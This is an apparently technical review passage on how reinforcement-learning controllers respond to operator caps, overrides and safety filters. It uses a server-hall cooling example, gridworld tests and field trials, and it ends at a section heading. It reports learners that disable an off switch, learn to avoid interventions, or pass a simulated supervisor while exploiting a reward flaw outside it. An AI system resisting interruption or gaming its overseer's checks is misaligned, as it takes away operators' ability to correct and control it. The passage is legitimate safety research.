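Suppose the server hall has two possible temperatures and the discount factor is 0.9. The costs in the table combine energy with a penalty for overheating, and the reward is the negative of the cost.

| Temperature | Valve opening | Cost of the step | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.5 | 3 | 25 °C |
| 25 °C | 0 | 0 | 27 °C |
| 27 °C | 1 | 4 | 25 °C |
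| 27 °C | 0.4 | 5 | 25 °C |
| 27 °C | 0 | 10 | 27 °C |

Without a cap, the best policy shuts the valve at 25 °C and opens it fully at 27 °C. Its return from 25 °C is −18.9, compared with −30 for holding the hall at 25 °C.

An operator now caps the valve at 0.4 whenever the hall is above 26 °C. The software enforces the cap crudely, by shutting the valve for one step if the learner proposes an opening above 0.4. The next table shows which proposal each learner rates highest, assuming its values have converged.

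| Learner | Proposal at 25 °C | Proposal at 27 °C | Return from 25 °C under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 1 | −90 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 0 | 1 | −90 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.5 | 1 | −30 |
| Direct reward maximization | 0 | 0.4 | −23.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa let the hall warm up and then keep proposing 1, so the valve stays shut and the hall never cools. Empirical Sarsa learns a value of −100 for 27 °C and holds the hall at 25 °C. If a disturbance warmed the hall anyway, empirical Sarsa would still propose 1, because its table lists a value of −31 for executing 1 and −32 for executing 0.4. Direct reward maximization finds that a proposal of 0.4 is executed.

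If the software clipped the proposal to 0.4 instead, all four learners would let the hall warm for a return of −23.7, and changing the proposal would not improve that return. If an opening of 0.4 also carried a penalty of 8 instead of 5, empirical Sarsa and direct reward maximization would hold the hall at 25 °C for a return of −30. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would still let it warm, for a return of −37.9.

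In this example, the learner that adapts most fully to overrides also does what the operator wants. But Langlois and Everitt tested a supervisor that checked policies in simulation before allowing them to act. Direct reward maximization produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flaw in the reward outside it.

In the table, Q-learning records executed actions. If it records proposed actions instead, the override becomes part of the plant, and Q-learning also learns to propose 0.4. Langlois and Everitt note that an override can be treated as part of the plant only if it depends on what the policy proposes in the current state. Their simulated supervisor reacts to what the policy would do in another state, so its overrides can't be treated this way.

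### When the values converge

Langlois and Everitt proved that tabular Q-learning converges to the values of the plant without overrides if the states and actions are finite, the plant executes every action in every state infinitely often, and the learner observes the executed actions. The proof also requires bounded rewards and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also settles on the highest-valued actions. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equation has a solution.

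A permanent cap violates the condition that every action be executed. In the warm hall, the valve never opens fully at 27 °C, so the table entry for that opening keeps its initial value. Random exploration doesn't help, because the software also blocks random proposals of 1. If every entry starts at 0, a full opening seems to carry no penalty, and Q-learning proposes it forever. If every entry starts at −100, an opening of 0.4 looks better once the learner has tried it, and Q-learning appears to respect the cap. The learned behaviour therefore depends on an arbitrary initial value. A controller trained before the cap avoids this problem because it already has an accurate value for the full opening. An intermittent cap also lets the controller learn that value during uncapped hours.

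Orseau and Armstrong restore the condition by letting some overrides fail. In one version of their scheme, an override succeeds on the nth visit to a state with probability 1 − 1/√n, and the policy explores at random with probability 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, one override in 100 still fails. With three possible actions, the chance of trying one that neither the policy nor the override prefers is 1/(3n) on the nth visit. The sum of these chances is infinite, as the proof requires, but it grows so slowly that a year of five-minute steps in the same state would give about four trials. Few engineers would accept a safety limit designed to fail sometimes, so data from uncapped operation is a more practical way to meet the condition.

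### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small tests that require opposite responses when an agent's actions are changed. In both, the agent moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. In Off-Switch, the direct route crosses a cell where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route over a button that disables this interruption. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, but most of its later moves are then random, so it takes much longer to reach the goal.

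The designers want the agent to leave the button alone and avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt ran both tests with tabular learners, except for the evolution strategy, which searched over policies directly. They shrank the whisky grid and biased the random moves away from the goal to make learning easier.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
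| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the learners behaved as wanted in both tests. Q-learning leaves the button alone because its values ignore the interruption. For the same reason, it values the position after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. The final policies agreed with the theory, although virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during some Off-Switch runs. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed step size they used there, which the convergence proof doesn't allow.

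A cooling plant can present the same trade-off. Suppose opening a valve abruptly saves energy but gradually damages the valve until it sticks at 0.4. A Q-learning controller that records valve positions would value the damaged plant as if the valve could still open fully, so it would have no reason to protect the valve. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a causal analysis of how agents respond to changes in their environment, makes the general point that ignoring the override mechanism usually reduces reward.

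Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the wanted behaviour in both tests by choosing how to treat each kind of change. For the plant, the software would record the executed opening when an operator caps the valve and the commanded opening when the valve is damaged, so that the damage counts as part of the plant. The state would also have to include the valve's condition, and the software would have to distinguish a valve stopped by a cap from one stopped by a fault.

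Sometimes a controller should plan for an operator's cap rather than ignore it. Orseau and Armstrong discuss interruptions scheduled in advance, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m., and want the agent to prepare for them without resisting. A controller that ignores a maintenance cap planned for the afternoon won't cool the hall beforehand.

### Tests with neural networks

In the original tests, Leike and colleagues used neural networks instead of tables. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, a network-based relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruption, but only after the researchers changed its software to learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. Rainbow also drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update avoided it. The researchers dropped the worst quarter of the training runs because A2C was unstable, so the results are better evidence of what the algorithms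 can learn than of how reliably they learn it.

Summing rewards over several steps, a common training setting, can make an algorithm that otherwise ignores overrides partly adapt to them. Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its target summed rewards over three steps instead of one, because those rewards already included the effects of the random moves.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns on-policy and still ignores overrides. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, are harder to classify. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with an override that favoured the actions the policy was least likely to propose. The evolution strategy averaged a reward of 0.55, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa, and −0.54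 for REINFORCE. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave an exact account to later work.

A more recent experiment shows that overrides can also disturb a network's memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), Conrad, Panda and colleagues trained PPO policies with recurrent memory to steer a simulated drone through traffic. They excluded overridden steps from the direct policy update, but the critic still learned from the whole flight. Actions the policy proposed before an override could therefore receive credit or blame for what happened during it, so the policy could learn to avoid overrides. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because overrides in training started at random times, regardless of what the drone was doing.

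Conrad and colleagues then compared flights with and without an override from the same starting conditions. In 23 per cent of pairs, the standard policy failed after an override but succeeded without one. Clearing the policy's memory when it regained control made collisions more common. The best of three new network designs, which received the last proposed action and a signal showing whether an override had replaced it, reduced these failures to 7 per cent. The simulations were two-dimensional, and the researchers say more training runs would make the results more robust.

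Some methods deliberately train a network to avoid overrides. One of them, RLIF, gives a negative reward when an intervention starts, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested RLIF on a simulated lander with a supervisor that intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether. Their own method also kept the new policy close to an earlier one that contained some information about the task, and it landed successfully. A learner rewarded only for avoiding overrides could likewise hold the warm hall at 25 °C, however much energy that took.

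### How far the results for tables transfer

The convergence proofs don't cover a controller with continuous temperatures and valve openings, because it can't visit every state and action even once and relies on a network to generalize from the ones it has visited. Even for a simple linear approximation, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove only that Q-learning converges to a bounded set, which is much weaker than converging to the correct values (*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*).

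A neural network can also do badly on a problem that a tabular method solves easily. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025), DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning that Rainbow builds on, scored 1.00 on a four-by-four grid when given a minimal description of the state, but 0.10 when given an image.

When training adjusts the values a network assigns to some openings, it can also change the value of a nearby blocked opening. A controller that should in theory ignore a permanent cap may therefore drift towards proposing larger or smaller openings.

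The four objectives still help predict the direction in which a network will adapt, and the results for Rainbow and A2C agree with them. They are least informative for PPO with a long-lasting cap, where neither the theory nor these experiments establish what the policy will learn. An engineer can test this in a simulator by training the controller with the cap and logging its proposals and the hall temperatures. Proposals that remain above the cap suggest that the learner is ignoring it, unless clipping gives them all the same effect. If the hall stays just below the temperature at which the cap begins, that suggests the learner is avoiding the cap.

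## Training with the bound in place

A designer who knows a bound in advance can apply it throughout training, so that the policy learns from the actions the plant will receive. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the policy and its filter together can achieve as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. One condition is that the filter never changes, which an operator's cap normally violates.

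### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues start from an ordinary MDP and a set of failure states that the plant must never enter, such as a hall temperature above 27 °C. The *maximal safe set* is the largest control invariant set without failure states, so it contains every state from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the plant in this set.

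A filter φ is *perfect* if it meets two conditions in every state of the maximal safe set:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

In the filtered MDP, the learner chooses a, while the reward and next state follow from φ(s, a). The theorem has three parts:

1. The plant never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever the learner proposes.
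2. An algorithm that converges on MDPs with fixed rules, discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible there, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

The first part follows from the definitions, as long as training starts in the safe set. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an MDP with fixed rules, discounting and bounded rewards. The third comes from comparing the equations for the best value in each problem:

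filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

original: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

In the filtered equation, s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). A perfect filter passes every safe action and never outputs an unsafe one, so as a ranges over all proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore taken over the same actions. When γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal. The filtered MDP is defined so that a policy's return in it equals the return of its executed actions on the real plant.

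Suppose a valve's reward equals its opening, openings above 0.4 are unsafe, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best safe value is 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. With a clipping filter, a policy earns 4 whether it always proposes 0.4 or always proposes 1. If the filter instead shut the valve whenever a proposal was unsafe, the best value would still be 4, but only a policy that always proposed 0.4 would earn it. The theorem holds for any substitute action, but the choice affects what the policy learns to propose.

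### Testing the assumptions

If a filter clips the valve at 0.3 when 0.4 would be safe, training stays safe and can still converge, but the best achievable value falls from 4 to 3. Avoiding this loss requires knowing the maximal safe set. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing a filter from that set don't scale beyond six continuous state variables, far fewer than a cooling plant has.

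Convergence also requires suitable step sizes and enough exploration. A permanent cap needn't prevent sufficient exploration, because the learner records its proposals and can propose a full opening as often as necessary. Neural networks are a more serious problem because action aliasing can leave a gradient-based learner stuck at a poor action, as in the pump-limit example. The theorem guarantees that a policy with the best safe return exists, but such a learner may not find it.

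The plant and the reward also have to stay the same. Coil fouling changes the plant over several months, so daily retraining may keep up with it, but a new energy price changes the reward overnight.

An operator's cap breaks the assumption of a fixed filter, because the same proposal in the same state can lead to a different executed action when the cap changes. In the two-valve loop, the cooling settles at half the sum of the openings, and the target is 0.5. Suppose the operator caps u1 at 0.3 throughout training. At the target, one optimal policy proposes (0.9, 0.7), and the plant receives (0.3, 0.7). Training doesn't correct the 0.9, since every proposal from 0.3 upwards has the same effect. If the policy keeps proposing these openings after training, the cooling rises to 0.8 if the operator lifts the cap, or falls to 0.4 if the operator instead tightens it to 0.1.

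Including the cap in the state can make the theorem apply again, but only if caps change according to a fixed probability rule. The maximal safe set would then shrink, because the plant must be able to stay safe under any cap that might come next. If an operator could shut both valves without warning for an unlimited time, a hall full of running servers would have no safe state.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

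Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In both, a small car had to stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task it drove to a target while avoiding four pillars, and in the Circle task it followed a circle as fast as possible. The policy received 72 sensor values in Goal and 40 in Circle, and set the torques of two wheels. They trained the filtered policies with SAC and ran each method five times. They compared the methods over 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

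The researchers first trained a fallback policy to avoid collisions. One filter used a learned safety estimate to decide when the fallback should take over. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action if the car could stop safely.

The simulating filter prevented every violation in both tasks. The filter based on the learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. The unfiltered methods were SAC with episodes that ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits violations on average. Both filtered policies ended with returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. In Circle, the policy trained with the simulating filter learned fastest and reached the highest return.

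These results fit the theorem, though neither filter was perfect as the theorem defines it. The fallback policy also needed two million training steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policies, and the violation counts don't cover those steps. The simulating filter relied on the car being safe once it had stopped. A server hall has no equivalent safe stopped state, because it keeps warming when the valves are shut.

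### Learning the filter and the policy together

*FAITH*, published in October 2026, doesn't need a finished filter at the start. A safety critic estimates the worst future harm that would follow from an action, with positive values for violations. The filter is a second network that learns to minimize

‖executed action − proposed action‖² + λ × max(predicted harm + margin, 0)

The weight λ grows during training, so the filter increasingly prioritises safety. If every action leads to some harm, the formula favours the least harmful ones, whereas projection has no solution because the set of safe actions is empty. PPO trains the task policy on the filtered outcomes, using only the task reward.

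The researchers tested the parts of this design on two simulated tasks, with three training runs for each version. In the first, a point mass with limited acceleration had to stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, although the reward favored going outside. The second was a version of the Circle task.

| Training of the task policy | Point mass: return | Point mass: safe runs | Circle: return | Circle: safe runs |
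|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a filter that is still learning | −220.64 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| Through a finished, fixed filter | −221.09 | 99.98% | 18.46 | 100% |
| Without the filter's corrections | −230.45 | 97.52% | 8.96 | 98.44% |

Training through the filter brought the point mass's return within 1 per cent of the best possible value, −219.37. In Circle, leaving out the corrections during training more than halved the return. A filter that changed during training did no worse than a fixed one, even though the theorem assumes a fixed filter. But that filter changed while the policy was still learning, whereas an operator may cap a valve after learning has stopped.

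The gain was smaller on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk at a given speed and stay out of protected areas. Without a filter, it was safe in 80.37 per cent of 4,096 runs and had a return of 2,428. *FAITH* raised safety to 99.95 per cent with a return of 2,365. A simpler barrier filter, added to the policy that had trained without one, raised safety to 99.71 per cent with a return of 2,362. More cautious settings of that filter also reached 99.95 per cent, but the return was at most 2,182. Training through the filter therefore brought little improvement over a well-tuned filter on this task.

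When the researchers also pushed the robot hard at the start, *FAITH* was safe in 85.45 per cent of runs, compared with 84.52 per cent for the best barrier filter. Its return was lower (80.0 compared with 115.5) because the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

### Competitive robots

*Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, extends the optimality theorem to two opponents. In its game, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end line on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force violations. With the filter in place, they then trained the two task policies against each other and against earlier versions.

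The theorem concerns *equilibria*, pairs of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. If both filters are perfect, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, because any safe policy that did better would pass through the filter unchanged and do better in the filtered game too. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that plays unsafely.

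The researchers compared their policies with four kinds trained without the filter, and tested each of these both without the filter and with it added after training. The table gives average win rates over five training runs. In the second game, one robot attacked and the other defended.

| Training | Race, no filter | Race, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, with filter |
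|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Penalty adjusted to meet a budget | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the race, adding the filter after training made all four kinds of policy safer but didn't make them competitive. In attack and defence, the best of them did 22 percentage points worse with the filter. The researchers attribute this to the policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which made the filter intervene often.

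The policies trained behind the filter were also harder to exploit. In the race, their strongest opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11 per cent of games, compared with 54 to 75 per cent for the other policies' strongest opponents. An opponent trained specifically to beat them might have done better. The learned filter was imperfect, and the policies still broke a rule in about one game in ten. Against a human, the robot succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences. The next best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but the difference is too small to mean much.

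### Dependence on the filter

Training behind a filter gives a policy little incentive to propose safe actions if the filter's corrections carry no penalty. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained policies for teams of three simulated robots crossing an arena with four obstacles. A barrier-function filter prevented collisions during training. When the researchers removed it, policies trained with SAC reached all their goals but collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. In the quadrotor study, a lightly penalized policy failed almost as completely without its filter.

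Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. One is action aliasing, which can lead the critic to assign a dangerous proposal as high a value as its safe correction. The other is that the training data contain few near-collisions, because the filter prevented them. They addressed the aliasing with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions, and the collision rate fell to 8.0 per cent. But when they ran the same policy on 16 robots, the robots collided in every episode, because the training data included no scenes that crowded.

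The remedy for the missing data was to *distil* the filter into the policy. The software generates artificial states in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle, computes what the filter would do there, and trains the policy to copy it. No robot has to enter these states. In tests with three robots, neither learning method had any collisions after distillation. With 16 robots, collisions fell to 7 per cent for implicit Q-learning and 13 per cent for SAC. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

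For robots that set their velocity directly, the researchers also prove a limit on the remaining danger. Let h be the distance to the edge of a safety margin around an obstacle. The filter requires h to shrink no faster than αh. If the policy never exceeds this rate by more than ν, a robot that starts outside the margin always satisfies

h ≥ −ν/α

With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot goes at most 5 cm into the margin, however long it runs. Each time step shrinks the effect of earlier errors by a fixed fraction, so the errors don't build up. The bound is weaker for robots controlled through acceleration, including those in the collision tests.

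A controller may still need its safety filter after training, even if the filter's corrections have become small. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues trained a simulated car to drift round bends, and the corrections shrank as training went on. They suggested removing the filter after enough training to save computing time, but didn't test this. Without the filter, a single action could take the car into a state that the filter had kept out of the training data.

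Training with a filter can also lead an agent to learn habits that the filter's designer didn't intend. In *ShieldNN* (2020), agents trained with an obstacle-avoidance filter hit the curb more often than agents trained without it, both in training and in later tests.

### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the learning objective and leaves the executed action alone. A *constrained MDP* adds a cost for each step and a budget d:

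maximize E[return] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to combine the return and the cost in a *Lagrangian*:

L = E[return] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost reduces L. Training adjusts the policy to increase L. It also raises λ while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the cost is under budget. *FAITH* criticizes this back-and-forth as unstable.

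A policy can often get more reward by letting its cost rise to the limit. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), four algorithms trained simulated robots on two tasks with a cost limit of 50, and their average costs ended between 47.9 and 50.4. Individual episodes could have had much higher costs than these averages.

If a designer limits a valve's *average* opening to 0.4, the policy can open it fully 40 per cent of the time and shut it for the rest. A cap of 0.4 at every step would prevent this. If the operator chose 0.4 because the unit leaks at larger openings, the average limit would let it leak on two steps out of five. Limiting the average number of violations has the same weakness, since an average of one per day allows 100 on a single day if the other 99 days have none.

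A budget of zero comes closer to a hard bound. If costs are never negative and their expected total is zero, the probability of a violation is zero. But the learner must estimate the expected cost from experience, which usually means committing some violations first. Nothing blocks a bad action when the policy runs, either. In the trials against a human, the CPO policy broke a rule in all ten attacks. It broke none in defence, but only because it stayed passive, and it never succeeded.

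A cost estimate also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Under a new cap, the plant reaches different states, and a policy that met its budget in training may exceed it. Average budgets are better suited to quantities that accumulate, such as monthly energy use or valve wear.

### Training over many bounds

A designer who can't predict an operator's cap can sample a different cap for each training episode. There is more evidence on random actuator faults, which raise a similar problem. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, simulated a floating robot with eight thrusters. In each training episode, up to four thrusters lost some of their thrust, stopped working or stuck open. The critic received exact information about the faults during training, but the policy never did.

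The robot reached its goal and stayed there in 70.2 per cent of episodes with four faulty thrusters. A policy trained without faults succeeded in 4.8 per cent, and one given the exact faults as input succeeded in 82.4 per cent. When the faults began partway through an episode, the success rate was still 64.7 per cent.

A dead thruster is equivalent to one with a cap of zero. With four dead thrusters, the success rate was 52.2 per cent for the policy without fault information and 80.1 per cent for the policy with it. This is a strong reason to make a valve cap an input, since the software can read it directly. Informing the critic also mattered, since policies with memory but an uninformed critic succeeded at most 4.0 per cent of the time. It is less clear how much the random faults themselves contributed, because the paper also treats the 4.8 per cent as evidence about training *with* faults.

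Training with random faults can also make a policy worse. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained SAC with a random fault in 80 per cent of episodes. The faults covered weakened or delayed actuators and changes in mass, damping and friction. Average performance improved, but the policy did worse than ordinary SAC under some faults. A policy that has to cope with many conditions may respond less precisely to any one of them.

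To see what each kind of training prepares a policy for, suppose three policies for the two-valve loop have each learned their training task perfectly, and an operator then caps the first valve at 0.3.

| Training | Openings under the new cap | Cooling (target 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, with a budget for time spent off target | (0.3, 0.46) | 0.38 |
| Behind a fixed cap of 0.5 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.40 |
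| Random caps from 0.2 to 1, with the cap as an input | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 |

The first policy learned nothing about the cap during training, so it responds like the frozen policy in the earlier example. The second learned to open the other valve to 0.5, which suits only the cap it trained with. The third trained with similar caps and receives the current cap as an input. Without that input, it would have to infer the cap from the plant's response, which requires memory.

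### Bounds tighter than any in training

No published study seems to have trained a policy over a range of bounds and then tested it on a tighter one. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested only fault severities within the range used in training. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained policies on random sets of available actions and tested them on actions they had never used, but an unfamiliar set of actions isn't necessarily more restrictive. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing a change of conditions. Its tests include control surfaces stuck at angles between those used in training, and surfaces that move erratically for up to 10 seconds, which never happened in training.

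The closest direct evidence comes from a master's thesis, *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023). Grams trained agents to find a path in a setting without obstacles, then added obstacles that ruled out some directions of movement. The thesis compared penalties, projection, replacement, several forms of masking and two new methods. Only discrete masking worked when the agents had trained without the restrictions. Discrete masking gives each of a limited number of actions a value and chooses the best one still allowed, much as Luo and colleagues' controller chose among candidates. An actor that outputs a single action provides no alternative if that action is ruled out. When the agents trained with the restrictions, projection, masking and one of the new methods could all work, depending on the task.

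If the cap were lasting, discrete masking would still rely on values learned without it, and those values don't reflect the need to cool the hall in advance.

A bound tighter than any used in training can also make the target unreachable. Suppose the two-valve loop has a target of 0.7, so the openings must add up to 1.4, and training uses caps on the first valve from 0.5 to 1. The second valve can always supply the rest by opening to 0.9 at most. With a cap of 0.3, it would have to open to 1.1, which is past its limit of 1, so the plant can reach only 0.65. The target was reachable in every training episode, so the policy never had to learn what to do when it isn't. An engineer could check for this problem in a simulator by reserving the tightest caps for testing.

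## Evidence from cooling, energy and process plants

Field trials in cooling plants document fairly well which bounds applied to a learned controller and who set them, but give much less detail on how the bounds affected the controller. Few such trials exist, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployed systems has not kept up with the algorithms. Results from cooling, heating and electricity may not carry over to chemical or water-treatment plants, where a wrong command can spoil a product as well as waste energy.

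### Field trials in cooling plants

Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each of two sites. It chose setpoints for the chiller plant, and the existing equipment controllers tracked them. The planner was given all 59 limits on its actions. It also had to predict whether sensor readings would stay within 24 further limits, so it kept further from a limit when the predictions of its ten neural networks differed more.

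The plant's rule-based controller ran by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller's actions took effect. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no allowed action. Trane and the researchers could also switch the learned controller off, and Trane had to re-enable it by hand after any such exit.

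The two controllers ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar weather and load. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports energy savings of 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the commercial building, and describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller then had fewer useful choices because the equipment was close to its capacity.

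Some of the controller's output never took effect, even though the planner had access to the limits. In cold weather, some plants can cool water without running the chillers' compressors. When they do, commands that apply only to mechanical cooling have no effect. The controller always output the full set of commands, so different outputs could have the same result.

The trial also shows that the effect of a limit depends on which variable it applies to. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to command 47 °F from the chiller, which gave 45 °F in the pipe. Capping the command at 45 °F would have ruled out that setting and made the water colder than necessary.

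Google's own data centres had used a similar controller before these trials. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe two rounds of checks. The cloud software rejected actions that broke the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to the site's own rules. If the AI system violated a safety constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer was gradual to prevent sudden changes. Over nine months, the saving in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12 to about 30 per cent. The designers gave up some savings for safety by confining the system to a narrow operating range, but Gamble and Gao don't report how large those savings were.

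The economics survey doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have been predictive control, but Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The distinction matters little for action bounds, since both systems chose among actions that already met the known limits.

Lazic and colleagues put their range and step limits into the planner in a different way. It computed each fan or valve setting as

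next setting = clip(present setting + Δ · tanh(z), lowest, highest)

Here Δ is the largest allowed step, and the planner can choose any number for z. Since tanh(z) lies between −1 and 1, every planned setting respects both limits. The planner optimizes all the units together, so it can use one unit to compensate for another at its limit. The planner's average dollar cost was 6 per cent below that of the local PID controllers when both controlled the same air temperature, and 9 per cent below when the planner controlled the cold aisles directly. These figures come from about a day of operation for each version of the planner and a week for the PID controllers. Under low load with colder water, the PID controllers had the lower cost by the researchers' main measure.

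In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closest to varying an operator's restriction. They trained a policy on historical records, with reward penalties for high temperatures, and ran it for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policy set the fan speed and valve opening of each cooling unit it controlled. The operator first allowed it to control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all 11.

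The table shows the reduction in the cooling units' energy use per unit of server energy, compared with PID control in May.

| Units under the policy's control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4, in May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6, in September | 16% | 16% |
| All, in October or November | 21% | 20% |

The policy broke no temperature limits. Savings mostly grew as the operator relaxed the restriction, and separate tests with different numbers of units showed the same trend. But the later trials took place months after the May baseline, so other conditions may have changed too. The measure also leaves out the plant that chills the water, and the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more. Most importantly, the researchers knew which units the policy controlled, so the restriction was not hidden.

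### Projection in simulated energy systems

In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) tested the enforcement of known limits in simulation. Their first policy set the temperature of the water that heated a 600 m² space on a university campus. The water had to stay between 20 and 65 °C, and the room between 21.9 and 25.5 °C when people were in it. A simple linear model predicted the room temperature, and a projection changed the policy's three-hour plan as little as possible to meet both limits.

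The policy first learned to imitate a conventional controller, without the projection. The researchers then added the projection and compared three versions of the policy under one winter's weather. One was frozen, one kept learning but ignored the projection's gradient, and one used that gradient in learning. The training objective also included a per-sample loss on the projection's corrections. Heating demand in the table is relative to the conventional controller, and discomfort is the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants.

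| Controller | Heating demand | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 100 | 9.7% |
| Frozen policy with projection | 106 | 8.6% |
| Learning, ignoring the projection's slope | 101 | 9.2% |
| Learning through the projection | 93 | 9.7% |

The projection imposed a bound on the frozen policy that was absent from its training. The policy used 6 per cent more heat than the controller it had learned to imitate, but the projection also warmed the building before people arrived, so some of the extra heat improved comfort. Learning through the projection gave the lowest demand. Results for the two learning versions varied by 5 to 6 points between runs, and the final version's average came from five runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

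On some cold mornings, three hours of full heating couldn't bring the room into the comfort range. Chen and colleagues note that a longer planning period could help, because heating would start earlier.

Once a second, their second policy set the output of 21 solar installations on a simulated electricity network. The projection kept every voltage within its limits for a simulated week, even though the policy began with random parameters. A standard local control rule broke the limits 22 per cent of the time. The projection allowed for the known error of its network model, which made it slightly conservative. After a day of learning, the policy wasted almost as little solar energy as the best possible controller based on the same model.

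Available sunlight sets a constantly changing limit on each installation's output, as an operator's cap might. But the projection receives the current limit, and the policy's inputs include the generation at each site. The experiment therefore shows that a learned controller can work with a changing limit when the software receives the current value.

In the more recent design described in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), several policies propose actions for a data centre's cooling system. The software tests each proposal in a *digital twin*, a simulation kept matched to the real plant, and projects unsafe ones onto the allowed set. An expert can then approve the best action, change it or choose a conservative alternative. The reported energy saving of up to 4.09 per cent was measured in the digital twin, and the case study doesn't examine the effect of an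 expert's changes.

### The effect of an unannounced bound

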